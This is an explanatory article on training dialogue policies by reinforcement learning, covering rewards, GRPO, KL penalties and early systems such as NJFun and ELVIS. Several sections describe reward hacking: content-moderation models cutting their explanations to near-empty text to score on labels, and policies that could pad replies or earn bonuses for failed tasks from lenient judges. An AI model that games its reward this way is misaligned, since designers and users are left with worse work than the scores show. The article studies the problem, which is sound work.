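# Reinforcement learning for steering conversations: dialogue policies, their rewards and how the rewards are gamed

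## How a conversation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

A dialogue policy is the rule a conversational system uses to choose its next move based on the conversation so far. The move may be a question, a confirmation, an attempt at persuasion, a word of comfort or a goodbye. Programmers wrote the earliest policies by hand. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also trained them by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions, receives a number called the reward for how well things went, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The early systems booked tickets or looked up information and had only a handful of moves. Researchers now use the same method to train large language models, for which any stretch of text can be a move.

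Designers can't measure the quality of a conversation directly, so they base the reward on something they can measure, such as whether a booking went through or which of two replies people preferred. This substitute is called a proxy reward, and a policy can sometimes raise it without improving the conversation.

Managing a conversation in this sense differs from moderating one. A moderator, human or automatic, decides whether to leave up, label or take down a message that somebody has already written. A dialogue policy produces the next contribution itself and decides when to speak and when to stop, so it changes what the other person says next. Reinforcement learning is attractive here because the value of a move often becomes clear only several turns later.

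### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model a conversation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert did so in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), which treats the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem. Gao, Galley and Li describe the parts of the model in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018). The dialogue state $s_t$ is the information about the conversation so far that the policy uses to choose an action at turn $t$. For a cinema booking, it might include the film, the city and a note that the number of tickets is still missing. The action $a_t$ is what the system does next, such as asking for that number or searching a database. The user is the environment, and the user's answer moves the conversation to a new state with probability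 $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Each step also brings a reward $r_t$, which may be zero until the conversation ends. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole conversation, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

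The expectation averages over the policy's random choices and users' possible answers. With few states and actions, designers could estimate the components by counting, as *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) did for the NJFun system using recorded dialogues.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters. In conversation it rarely does, because speech recognisers make mistakes and users don't say everything they want. Gao and colleagues describe a partially observable version of the model, in which the system maintains a probability distribution over the states it might be in and uses it to choose actions. Solving this version exactly takes too much computation, so builders approximate. With a language model, they can use the whole transcript as the state and don't have to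 choose which facts to keep, though the user's actual goal remains hidden.

Much language-model training uses a different simplification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that in many methods the prompt is the state, the complete reply is the action, and the problem ends after one reward. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit. It is single-turn training, which ignores how a reply affects the user's next message. Multi-turn training keeps the sequence of turns. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) trained models to ask clarifying questions by giving a single reward to an entire conversation, without assuming that the reward could be divided among the turns.

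None of this determines what the reward should be. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, a booking system should minimise the number of turns per session while a social chatbot should maximise it, so the same twenty-turn exchange could count as a failure for the booking system and a success for the chatbot.

### What one extra turn is worth

An invented example shows how much hangs on such choices. A system has heard a request for two seats on Friday evening. It can book at once, or it can first read the details back and ask whether they are right. Booking at once gets the user the right tickets 60% of the time. Reading back catches some of the errors and raises this to 80%, but takes one more turn. Let success be worth 1, failure 0, and the extra turn cost $c$. Then

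$$J(\text{confirm}) = 0.8 - c, \qquad J(\text{book at once}) = 0.6.$$

At a turn cost of 0.1, confirming scores 0.7 and not confirming scores 0.6, so successful training produces a system that confirms. At a turn cost of 0.3, confirming scores only 0.5, so successful training produces a system that does not confirm. The users, the tickets and the error rate are the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour comes only from the reward. The switch happens at $c = 0.2$, where the turn cost equals the gain in success rate from confirming.

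The point at which confirming stops being worthwhile depends on how the designer writes the reward, even when the goals are much the same. Gao and colleagues report that designers commonly score a failed dialogue at −1. With a per-turn penalty of $c$, confirming is then worth $0.8 - 0.2 - c = 0.6 - c$ and booking at once is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so confirming wins even when $c$ is 0.3. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a penalty in which each question multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$. Under that rule, confirming wins whenever $0.8\gamma > 0.6$, that is, for any $\gamma$ above 0.75. They argue that some penalty is necessary because each answer makes a correct final result more likely, so an agent that wasn't penalized for questions could go on asking forever.

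### From scored replies to a changed policy

One family of methods estimates the value of each action directly. The quantity $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In the booking example at a turn cost of 0.1, $Q$ is 0.7 for confirming and 0.6 for booking, and the system picks the larger. This suits a short menu of moves. A language model has far too many possible replies to list, so its trainers usually adjust the policy itself, by a method called policy gradient. In its simplest form, for a conversation $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the direction of change is

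$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The system holds a conversation, choosing each move at random according to its current probabilities, and the conversation receives a score. For each move the system made, the training program works out which small change to the parameters $\theta$ would have made that move more probable, then changes them in that direction in proportion to the score. The process repeats with the updated model. The probabilities of the user's answers do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on $\theta$, so the system can be trained through conversations with real or simulated users without a theory of how users respond.

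Raw scores make this noisy. If every conversation earns between 9 and 10, every move gets a strong push upwards, good or bad. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, so that only moves that did better than expected gain ground; the difference is called the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, takes the baseline from the policy's own other attempts. It samples a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes for each

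$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the booking system handles the same request four times, with a penalty of 0.1 for the extra turn needed to confirm. Twice it confirms and succeeds, for a reward of 0.9 each time. Twice it books at once, and one attempt succeeds (1.0) while the other fails (0). The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are +0.49, +0.49, +0.74 and −1.72. The lucky unconfirmed booking is reinforced most. Training on this group still favours confirming, because the advantages of the two unconfirmed attempts sum to −0.98, but a smaller or unluckier group could have favoured booking without confirmation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

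*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when all the replies in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero, no matter how many of them were wrong. The model therefore learns nothing from that group. GRPO also limits the size of each update by clipping. It divides the probability of a reply under the new parameters by its probability when the system sampled it. Once that ratio leaves a narrow range around 1, changing it further in the rewarded direction does not increase the objective.

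These updates work on moves the policy already makes. *DeepSeekMath* found that training on mathematics problems made the majority answer among several samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. The model got better at choosing among answers it could already give. A reward for confirming therefore has no effect on a dialogue policy that never confirms during training.

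### Learned preferences and the KL penalty

A booking either succeeds or fails, but no such test exists for a comforting reply or a clear explanation. There, developers commonly train a reward model, which scores replies and supplies the reward. When it learns from people's choices between two replies, it is a preference model. The standard form is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$,

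$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two replies have equal scores, people are expected to prefer each one half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, they are expected to prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score, and train the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

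The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a preference model can rank two replies but can't establish that either is good. A person's choice also doesn't show why they made it. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which someone asks who South Africa's president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred that reply. It was more accurate, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and this pair alone doesn't determine which of these qualities a preference model should reward.

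A policy that trains hard against such a model may find replies that score well because the model is wrong about them. The common precaution is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's word probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

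where $\beta$ sets the price. Implementations often spread the charge over the reply word by word, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, while the reward arrives at the end. If the trained policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, that word costs $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The charge depends on how unusual the wording has become. Whether the change was for better or worse does not enter into it.

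The penalty is also hard to compute exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible reply. Programs therefore estimate it from samples, and how they use the estimate affects training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on mathematics problems. Training was stable when they subtracted the log-ratio above from the reward. When they instead put it in the loss, the function that training minimises directly, its average push on the parameters was zero, and some runs became unstable. Two projects that both report "a KL penalty" may therefore have constrained their models by quite different amounts.

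Researchers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty at all. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that got better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that removing it is often unwise because it helps prevent incoherent output, but acknowledges that it also limits how much the policy can learn. The right choice probably depends largely on the reward. Rewards for conversation mostly come from a learned estimate of what people like, which leaves more room for error than a program that checks a numerical answer.

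### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward without improving, or while harming, what it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal basis. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

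$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The proxy, in other words, ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is incomplete, and the robot may well leave the kitchen dirty. But it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, omissions are safe here as long as everything left out matters no more, together, than any single thing kept in. A booking reward that ignores courtesy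 is also incomplete, and it becomes hackable once a curt conversation saves enough turns to outscore a courteous one that the designers would have preferred.

Safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The argument is short when a policy may pick between other policies at random at the start and follow its pick throughout. We can then mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, in any proportion. Any other policy ties with some mixture under the true reward and with some mixture under the proxy. If these mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. An unhackable proxy allows no such reversal,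 so the two rewards must rank all policies the same way.

By this standard nearly every reward used for dialogue is hackable, so the definition is a poor guide to when something has gone wrong. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy, so a mediocre result that still improves on the base policy need not count.

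The two definitions differ in the booking example. Suppose an extra turn lowers the value to users by 0.1, but the designers set the penalty at 0.3. Booking at once then scores higher under the proxy reward, but confirming first scores higher under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable by the 2022 definition, whatever training does. If the base policy confirmed half the time, its true value was 0.65, and training lowers it to 0.6. Laidlaw and colleagues would call that hacking. If the base policy never confirmed, training changes nothing, so the system stays worse than it could be but does not meet their definition of hacking.

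In practice, designers can seldom compare the proxy reward with the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes what typically happens in language models. Early in training, a higher proxy reward goes with better replies. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs on which the proxy is unreliable. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a designer who watches only that score can't tell that anything has changed.

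### The same risk in moderation

A content moderation model trained by reinforcement learning can exploit its reward in the same way as a dialogue policy, even though it doesn't hold conversations. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three classification tasks drawn from Meta's platforms. Each model read a piece of content and Meta's written rules, reasoned step by step, and decided whether the content violated the rules. The simplest reward checked whether the verdict matched an expert's label. The team used GRPO and removed the KL penalty after finding that the models did better without it.

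Under that reward, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became just a nearly empty preamble followed by "true" or "false". The reward was incomplete because it did not score the explanations, and the models raised their score by dropping them even though the designers wanted them. Factual errors in the explanations also appeared to fall during training, but mainly because shorter texts contain fewer statements that can be wrong. The models increasingly wrote rationales to fit the label and did not become better at grounding their reasoning in the content.

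Teaching the models from worked examples before reinforcement learning kept the explanations in the proper form but led to more unsupported claims in them. The team's main remedy was a reward with four equally weighted parts: a correct label, the required format, an explanation within a target length range, and a score for the reasoning against a written rubric. The rubric score came from human annotations or an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or check replies.

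On one task the researchers compared these rewards by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its accusations that are right. For Qwen 3 8B, adding the length term, which rewards longer explanations, to the label and format terms left F1 at 0.49, and adding the rubric as well raised it to 0.61. For Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, the length term raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.54, and the rubric raised it further to 0.60. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but both models improved with the rubric. However, F1 measures the verdicts, and the hack concerned the explanations. The researchers report that the rubric score for explanations kept rising for most of the training, but because that score was part of the reward, the rise could reflect either better reasoning or reasoning that merely suits the judge.

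## Rewards for completing a task

The researchers who first trained dialogue policies by reinforcement learning worked on telephone services. They knew roughly what success meant, since the caller should end up with the right winery, train or email, but they were less sure how the conversation should get there. Speech recognisers made frequent mistakes, and experts disagreed about how to cope with them. An open question such as "How may I help you?" lets callers say everything at once, but the answers are harder to recognise than answers to narrow questions, which collect one detail at a time. Checking every detail reassures some callers but annoys others.

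Designers usually chose a dialogue policy by building a few versions, having people call each one and comparing the results. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* points out that the cost of these trials limited designers to a handful of policies, out of many thousands of reasonable ones. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, by Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, treats design as an optimisation problem, which lets an algorithm search all of these policies. The search needs fewer calls than testing each policy separately because it estimates the value of each action in each state. For example, a call in which the system confirmed the town but not the time provides evidence about every policy that would make either choice in the same state.

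### NJFun

NJFun was a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. It needed three details from the caller (the type of activity, the location and the time of day) and then searched a database. In earlier simulations by Levin and colleagues, a dialogue system could even say goodbye in its opening state. The NJFun team instead fixed the system's action wherever the right choice was obvious and left two kinds of choice to learning.

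One was initiative. NJFun could ask an open question and have the recogniser listen for any of the details, or ask for one detail and listen only for that. When it had to ask again, it could also name one detail but still listen for the others. The other choice was whether to confirm a detail ("Did you say you want to go in the morning?") or move on. NJFun based these choices on seven features:

| Feature | Values | What it records |
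|---|---|---|
| Greet | 0, 1 | Whether the system has greeted the caller |
| Attribute | 1 to 4 | The detail in question: activity, location, time, or none left |
| Confidence | 0 to 4 | Low, medium or high recognition confidence, or the caller's "yes" or "no" to a confirmation |
| Value | 0, 1 | Whether the system has a value for this detail |
| Tries | 0 to 2 | How often it has asked for this detail |
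| Grammar | 0, 1 | Whether the recogniser listened broadly or only for the detail requested |
| History | 0, 1 | Whether earlier details caused trouble |

Only 62 combinations of these values can occur in a call. NJFun had two actions to choose from in 42 of them, which makes $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. The team left out information that might have helped, such as the average recognition confidence over the whole call, because with more states, a few hundred calls would have provided too little data on each.

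Fifty-four AT&T employees made the training calls. Each had six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. At every choice, the training version of NJFun picked randomly between two actions, so the 311 complete calls covered both. It opened with the narrow question in 155 calls and the open question in 156. In one call, the caller asked for winetasting in Lambertville in the morning. The recogniser garbled the sentence but picked out all three details with high confidence. NJFun accepted the activity without checking it, confirmed the town and the time, and searched the database.

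That call earned a reward of +1, because the search used exactly the three values in the task description. Any other search earned −1, and every earlier step earned 0. The team could compute this automatically because they had assigned the tasks themselves. After estimating the transition probabilities from the calls, they calculated the value of every action with

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

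They set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, after finding that reasonable alternatives led to the same policy. Q-value iteration starts from rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing, which carries the final reward back to earlier choices. Suppose 30 of the 40 calls that skipped the last confirmation ended in a correct search. Skipping it is then worth (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. Suppose also that skipping is the better choice at that point. An earlier action that leads there half the time, and otherwise to a state worth 0.1, is then worth 0.3.

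The resulting policy opened with "How may I help you?" and became more directive when it had to ask again. When it re-asked for the activity, it listened only for an activity, but when it re-asked for the location, it usually still listened for the time as well. It confirmed mainly when recognition confidence was low, but the threshold depended on which detail it was confirming, the grammar and whether the call had already gone badly. The researchers write that they would not have predicted the pattern of re-asking.

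### More completed tasks, no happier callers

In the test, 21 new callers made 124 complete calls to a version that followed the learned policy. They completed 64% of the tasks, compared with 52% in training. The p-value was 0.059, so if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The table gives average scores, with exact completion on its original scale from −1 to 1.

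| Measure (range) | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Details recognised correctly (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict: bad, so-so, good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
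| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The three measures computed from system logs all improved. None of the five measures that callers supplied changed significantly. Fewer callers gave very good or very bad ratings, but the team had no firm explanation for this.

NJFun's reward measured whether the system completed the task, not whether the caller was pleased, and it defined completion strictly. If NJFun missed the town and listed every New Jersey winery open in the morning, the reward was −1, even though the list would include the right winery and might satisfy the caller. A correct search earned +1 however tiresome the questions before it had been.

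This isn't reward hacking. Along with the higher reward, more callers found the right activity, which is what the designers wanted. Satisfaction would have to fall below its level under the training policy to count as harmed by reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Three of the five satisfaction averages fell slightly and two rose, all well within chance. A test with 21 callers could have missed a small decline, but the results give no good reason to think there was one.

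The gain in completion is less secure than it looks. The model built from the training calls predicted an average reward of 0.534 for the learned policy, equivalent to completing about 77% of tasks, but live callers completed 64%. Some shortfall is normal when an algorithm picks the best of trillions of policies using 311 calls, because the winner's lead is often partly luck. The same problem affects the team's comparison with five standard policies, which used the training calls that happened to follow each one. The learned policy averaged 0.67 on 12 such calls. A policy of always asking open questions and always confirming averaged 0.27 on 11 calls, almost exactly what the learned policy achieved in the live test. These are too few calls to show which policy is better, so a simple rule might have done as well as the learned policy.

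The change in completion rate also varied with callers' experience of the system. On callers' first two tasks, the rate fell from 66% in training to 55% in the test, a difference that could easily be chance. On their last four, it rose from 46% to 69% (p < 0.001). The reward gave every completed call the same weight, and most of the training calls came from people who had already used NJFun at least twice. The researchers suspect that the policy suited such callers slightly better, and they suggest retraining it if most users are new.

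### Fitting the reward to callers' ratings

If completion leaves out much of what callers care about, designers can add other measurements, but then they have to decide how much each one counts. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed deriving the weights from callers' ratings. It discusses two train-timetable systems from earlier research. One confirmed each detail explicitly and succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long. The earlier researchers had no way to determine whether the extra success was worth the extra length.

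PARADISE expresses performance as task success minus a weighted sum of costs:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i), \qquad N(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}.$$

The costs $c_i$ might be the number of utterances, or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The function $N$ puts success and the costs on a common scale by converting each to standard deviations from its average. Success is $\kappa = (P(A) - P(E))/(1 - P(E))$, where $P(A)$ is the share of details that the system and caller got right and $P(E)$ is the share they would get right by chance. Correcting for chance matters because getting 80% right is less impressive with two possible answers than with fifty. The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ come from a linear regression that predicts callers' satisfaction ratings from these quantities. Designers can then use the weights to score new calls without a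 survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 callers. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repair utterances. The more accurate system, with an average $\kappa$ of 0.83 against 0.66, scores lower because its dialogues contain many more repairs. The difference falls just short of significance, but the example shows that a reward fitted to satisfaction can score a system higher even though it gets more details wrong. Walker and colleagues also warn against applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks.

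Marilyn Walker then used the method to train ELVIS, which read people's email to them over the telephone. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, describes 219 training calls by 73 people. ELVIS chose at random who would lead the conversation, how to summarise a folder, and what to do when several messages matched a request. After each call, the person reported whether they had completed the task and answered a satisfaction survey with a maximum score of 40. The regression gave

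$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%}.$$

Comp is the caller's report of completion, which in some earlier work had predicted satisfaction better than an objective check. MRS is the mean recognition score, a measure of how well ELVIS understood the caller. BargeIn% is the rate at which callers interrupted, and Rejection% is the rate at which ELVIS said it hadn't understood. All four are on the common scale. MRS counted twice as much as Comp, and the length of the call dropped out.

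The plus sign on the last term is strange because it raises a call's score when ELVIS fails to understand more often. A likely reason is that the recognition score already penalizes these failures, and the separate term partly offsets that penalty. The plus sign does no harm in a formula that describes past calls, but it could in a reward, because a policy free to reject utterances might collect points by doing so. ELVIS could do little of this because Walker had fixed how it handled rejections. The function also explained only 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and the regression found factors that correlated with satisfaction in the training calls, which may not have caused it.

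Walker used the score as the reward at the end of each call and again calculated the value of each action by iteration. Under the best policy, ELVIS led the conversation. When several messages matched, it summarised them and began reading the first. It summarised the inbox by both sender and subject at the start of the call, and later by whichever of the two was more informative at that point. The test version used the later style throughout, because switching styles required information about the caller's progress through the experimental tasks, which a system in ordinary use would not have.

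Six new people made 18 test calls. Average satisfaction was 31.7, against 27.5 in training (p = 0.047), even though the average call was longer, at 369 seconds instead of 312. ELVIS is therefore a useful counterpart to NJFun, because its reward was fitted to satisfaction and satisfaction rose. The evidence is thin, though. Training calls in which ELVIS led the conversation had already averaged 28.9, so part of the gain came from dropping the less popular alternative. The recognition score, which has the largest weight in the reward, was no better in the test (0.81) than in training (0.82), and the six new people may simply have been easier to please.

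Walker also explains why completion alone would have been a poor reward here. Callers could finish the tasks with any version of ELVIS, so a reward for completion would have been the same for every strategy.

### Uncertainty and the price of a turn

NJFun reduced the recogniser's doubts to three levels of confidence about the current detail. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this hides part of the true situation, and that a partially observable model is often more appropriate. Steve Young and co-workers at the University of Cambridge developed such models for spoken dialogue. After taking action $a$ and receiving the recogniser's output $o$, the system updates its belief $b(s)$, the probability it assigns to state $s$:

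$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Trento or Torino, and the recogniser identifies the name correctly 70% of the time. If it reports Trento, the system's belief in Trento rises to 0.7. If the caller repeats the name and the recogniser reports Trento again, the belief rises to about 0.84, assuming independent errors. If it reports Torino the second time, the belief returns to 0.5. A system that kept only the latest result would put the probability of Torino at 0.7 and lose the evidence that one of the two results was wrong.

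*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a call to a Cambridge restaurant system in which the speech recogniser's best guess was a garbled question about a pub. The words "post code" appeared only in its fifth guess, but the system correctly gave the postcode because it processed several guesses together.

A belief tells the system how sure it is, and the reward determines how sure it needs to be. A typical reward for these systems combined a large bonus for success with a small charge for every turn. Su and colleagues used

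$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N,$$

where the indicator is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $N$ is the number of turns. One turn therefore costs as much as five percentage points of success, so a system that is already more than 95% sure of what the caller wants has nothing to gain by confirming it.

Data from ELVIS show how such a reward can go against callers' preferences. In training calls, the reported completion rate was 87% when ELVIS led and 80% when callers could lead, with averages of 21.5 and 17.0 caller turns. Under the restaurant system's formula, with caller turns as $N$, the average rewards would be −4.1 and −1.0, so training would favour letting callers lead. But callers gave higher satisfaction ratings when ELVIS led, averaging 28.9 against 25.0. The completion bonus would have to be above about 64, instead of 20, for the formula to favour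 the calls they preferred. Walker did not run this comparison, and a bonus meant for short restaurant enquiries may be a bad fit for email. But a designer cannot tell from the formula alone that 20 is too low, and would need ratings like Walker's to find out.

### Who decides whether the call succeeded

The formula also requires somebody to decide whether a dialogue succeeded. In an experiment, researchers can compare the dialogue with the task they assigned, but in ordinary use they don't know what the caller wanted. Even in experiments the comparison can mislead. Su and colleagues describe a person instructed to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The person asked only for the phone number, received it, and rated the call a success, although the objective measure counted it as a failure.

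Callers' ratings can also be wrong or missing, because paid participants forget parts of the task or answer carelessly, and real users often won't stay on the line to give feedback. An earlier remedy was to train only on dialogues where the two measures agreed, which in the Cambridge experiment meant collecting about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones.

Su and colleagues instead trained a reward model during live calls, at the same time as the policy. A neural network first turns each dialogue into a list of 64 numbers, $\mathbf{d}$. The team had trained this network on 8,565 earlier dialogues without any success labels, by having it compress each dialogue and reconstruct it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases and also reports its own uncertainty, then estimates the probability of success. It measures the similarity of two dialogues by

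$$k(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{d}') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d} - \mathbf{d}' \rVert^2}{2 l^2}\right) + \sigma_n^2.$$

The exponential term gives dialogues with similar numbers similar predictions, and $l$ sets how quickly one dialogue's influence on another fades with distance. The last term accounts for noise, so that one careless rating doesn't determine the prediction. If the estimated probability of success is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" It uses the answer as the reward and as a new example for the model. Outside that range, it doesn't ask and uses the model's prediction as the reward. The system asks every caller at the start and narrows the range over the first 50 dialogues.

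The team trained policies with four different sources of reward, using callers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Between dialogues 400 and 500, callers rated 91.7% of calls successful with the new method and 90.7% with the direct method, which used every caller's rating as the reward. This difference was well within the margin of error. The policy trained only on dialogues where the two measures agreed reached 85.0%. Over the next 350 dialogues, the new method's success rate was 90.9% while the direct method's fell to 87.1%, a statistically significant difference. The new method asked about 150 callers for feedback in each run, while the direct method asked every caller.

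However, the reward model often counted failed calls as successes. Over three runs, it rated 2,096 dialogues without asking the caller. Its ratings matched the callers' own 95% of the time, but rating every dialogue a success would have matched them 90% of the time. Callers had rated 204 of these dialogues as failures, and the model identified only 52% of them. The policy therefore received the full bonus of 20 for roughly 98 conversations that callers considered failures. Su and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failed dialogues to learn from, since the policy was improving while the reward model was being trained.

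A policy could in principle drift towards failures that still earn the bonus. There is no sign that this one did, since callers' ratings held steady up to dialogue 850. The policy chose among only 20 types of action, which probably limited how far it could drift. A language model writing its own replies has many more ways to earn the bonus for a failed task when the judge is too lenient.

### Success as a checklist

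Designers of language-model systems for booking and information tasks have often gone back to comparing the dialogue with a known goal. *Rewarding What Matters* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. Each dialogue comes with a list of the user's requirements, such as a cheap restaurant, and a list of what the user wants to know, such as its postcode. A system scores on Inform if it identifies the requirements and offers something suitable, and on Success if its output contains everything on the second list.

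Du and colleagues turned these tests into a reward that grows as the model writes its output. If $S$ is the set of values the user requested in this turn and $\hat{S}$ the set the model has produced so far, the reward for the reply is

$$R_g = \frac{|S \cap \hat{S}|}{|S|}\, \exp\left(-\beta\, \frac{|S \setminus \hat{S}|}{|S|}\right).$$

The fraction is the share of requests the reply has covered, and the exponential lowers the reward further for requests still missing. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of this further reduction. A similar formula rewards the model for identifying the user's requirements, and the total reward includes a KL penalty. The training is single-turn because each turn counts as a separate episode.

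The formula doesn't penalize information that the user didn't request. If a user asks for a phone number and a postcode, and $\beta = 1$, a reply with only the phone number earns about 0.30, and a reply with both earns 1. A reply that adds the address, the price range and the opening hours also earns 1. A model that can't determine what the user wants can therefore protect its reward by listing all the information it has. The Success measure doesn't penalize extra information either, so it wouldn't expose the problem. A live caller might interrupt or complain, but the users in these recorded dialogues can't react to the model's replies.

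On MultiWOZ 2.0, the larger of two models that Du and colleagues trained scored 92.4 on Success, compared with 88.0 for SPACE-3, the strongest earlier system on that measure. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches a human-written reply, was lower, at 17.2 against 19.3. Padding replies with unrequested information would produce that pattern, but so would many harmless changes of wording, so the results don't establish that the model learned to pad. A second dataset, of conversations with an in-car assistant, is a better check because its success measure also counts precision, so unrequested information lowers the score. There the model scored 86.1, compared with 83.6 for GALAXY, the best earlier system, and the two had the same BLEU score. Padding alone is unlikely to explain that improvement.

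## Hand-written rewards and artificial conversation partners

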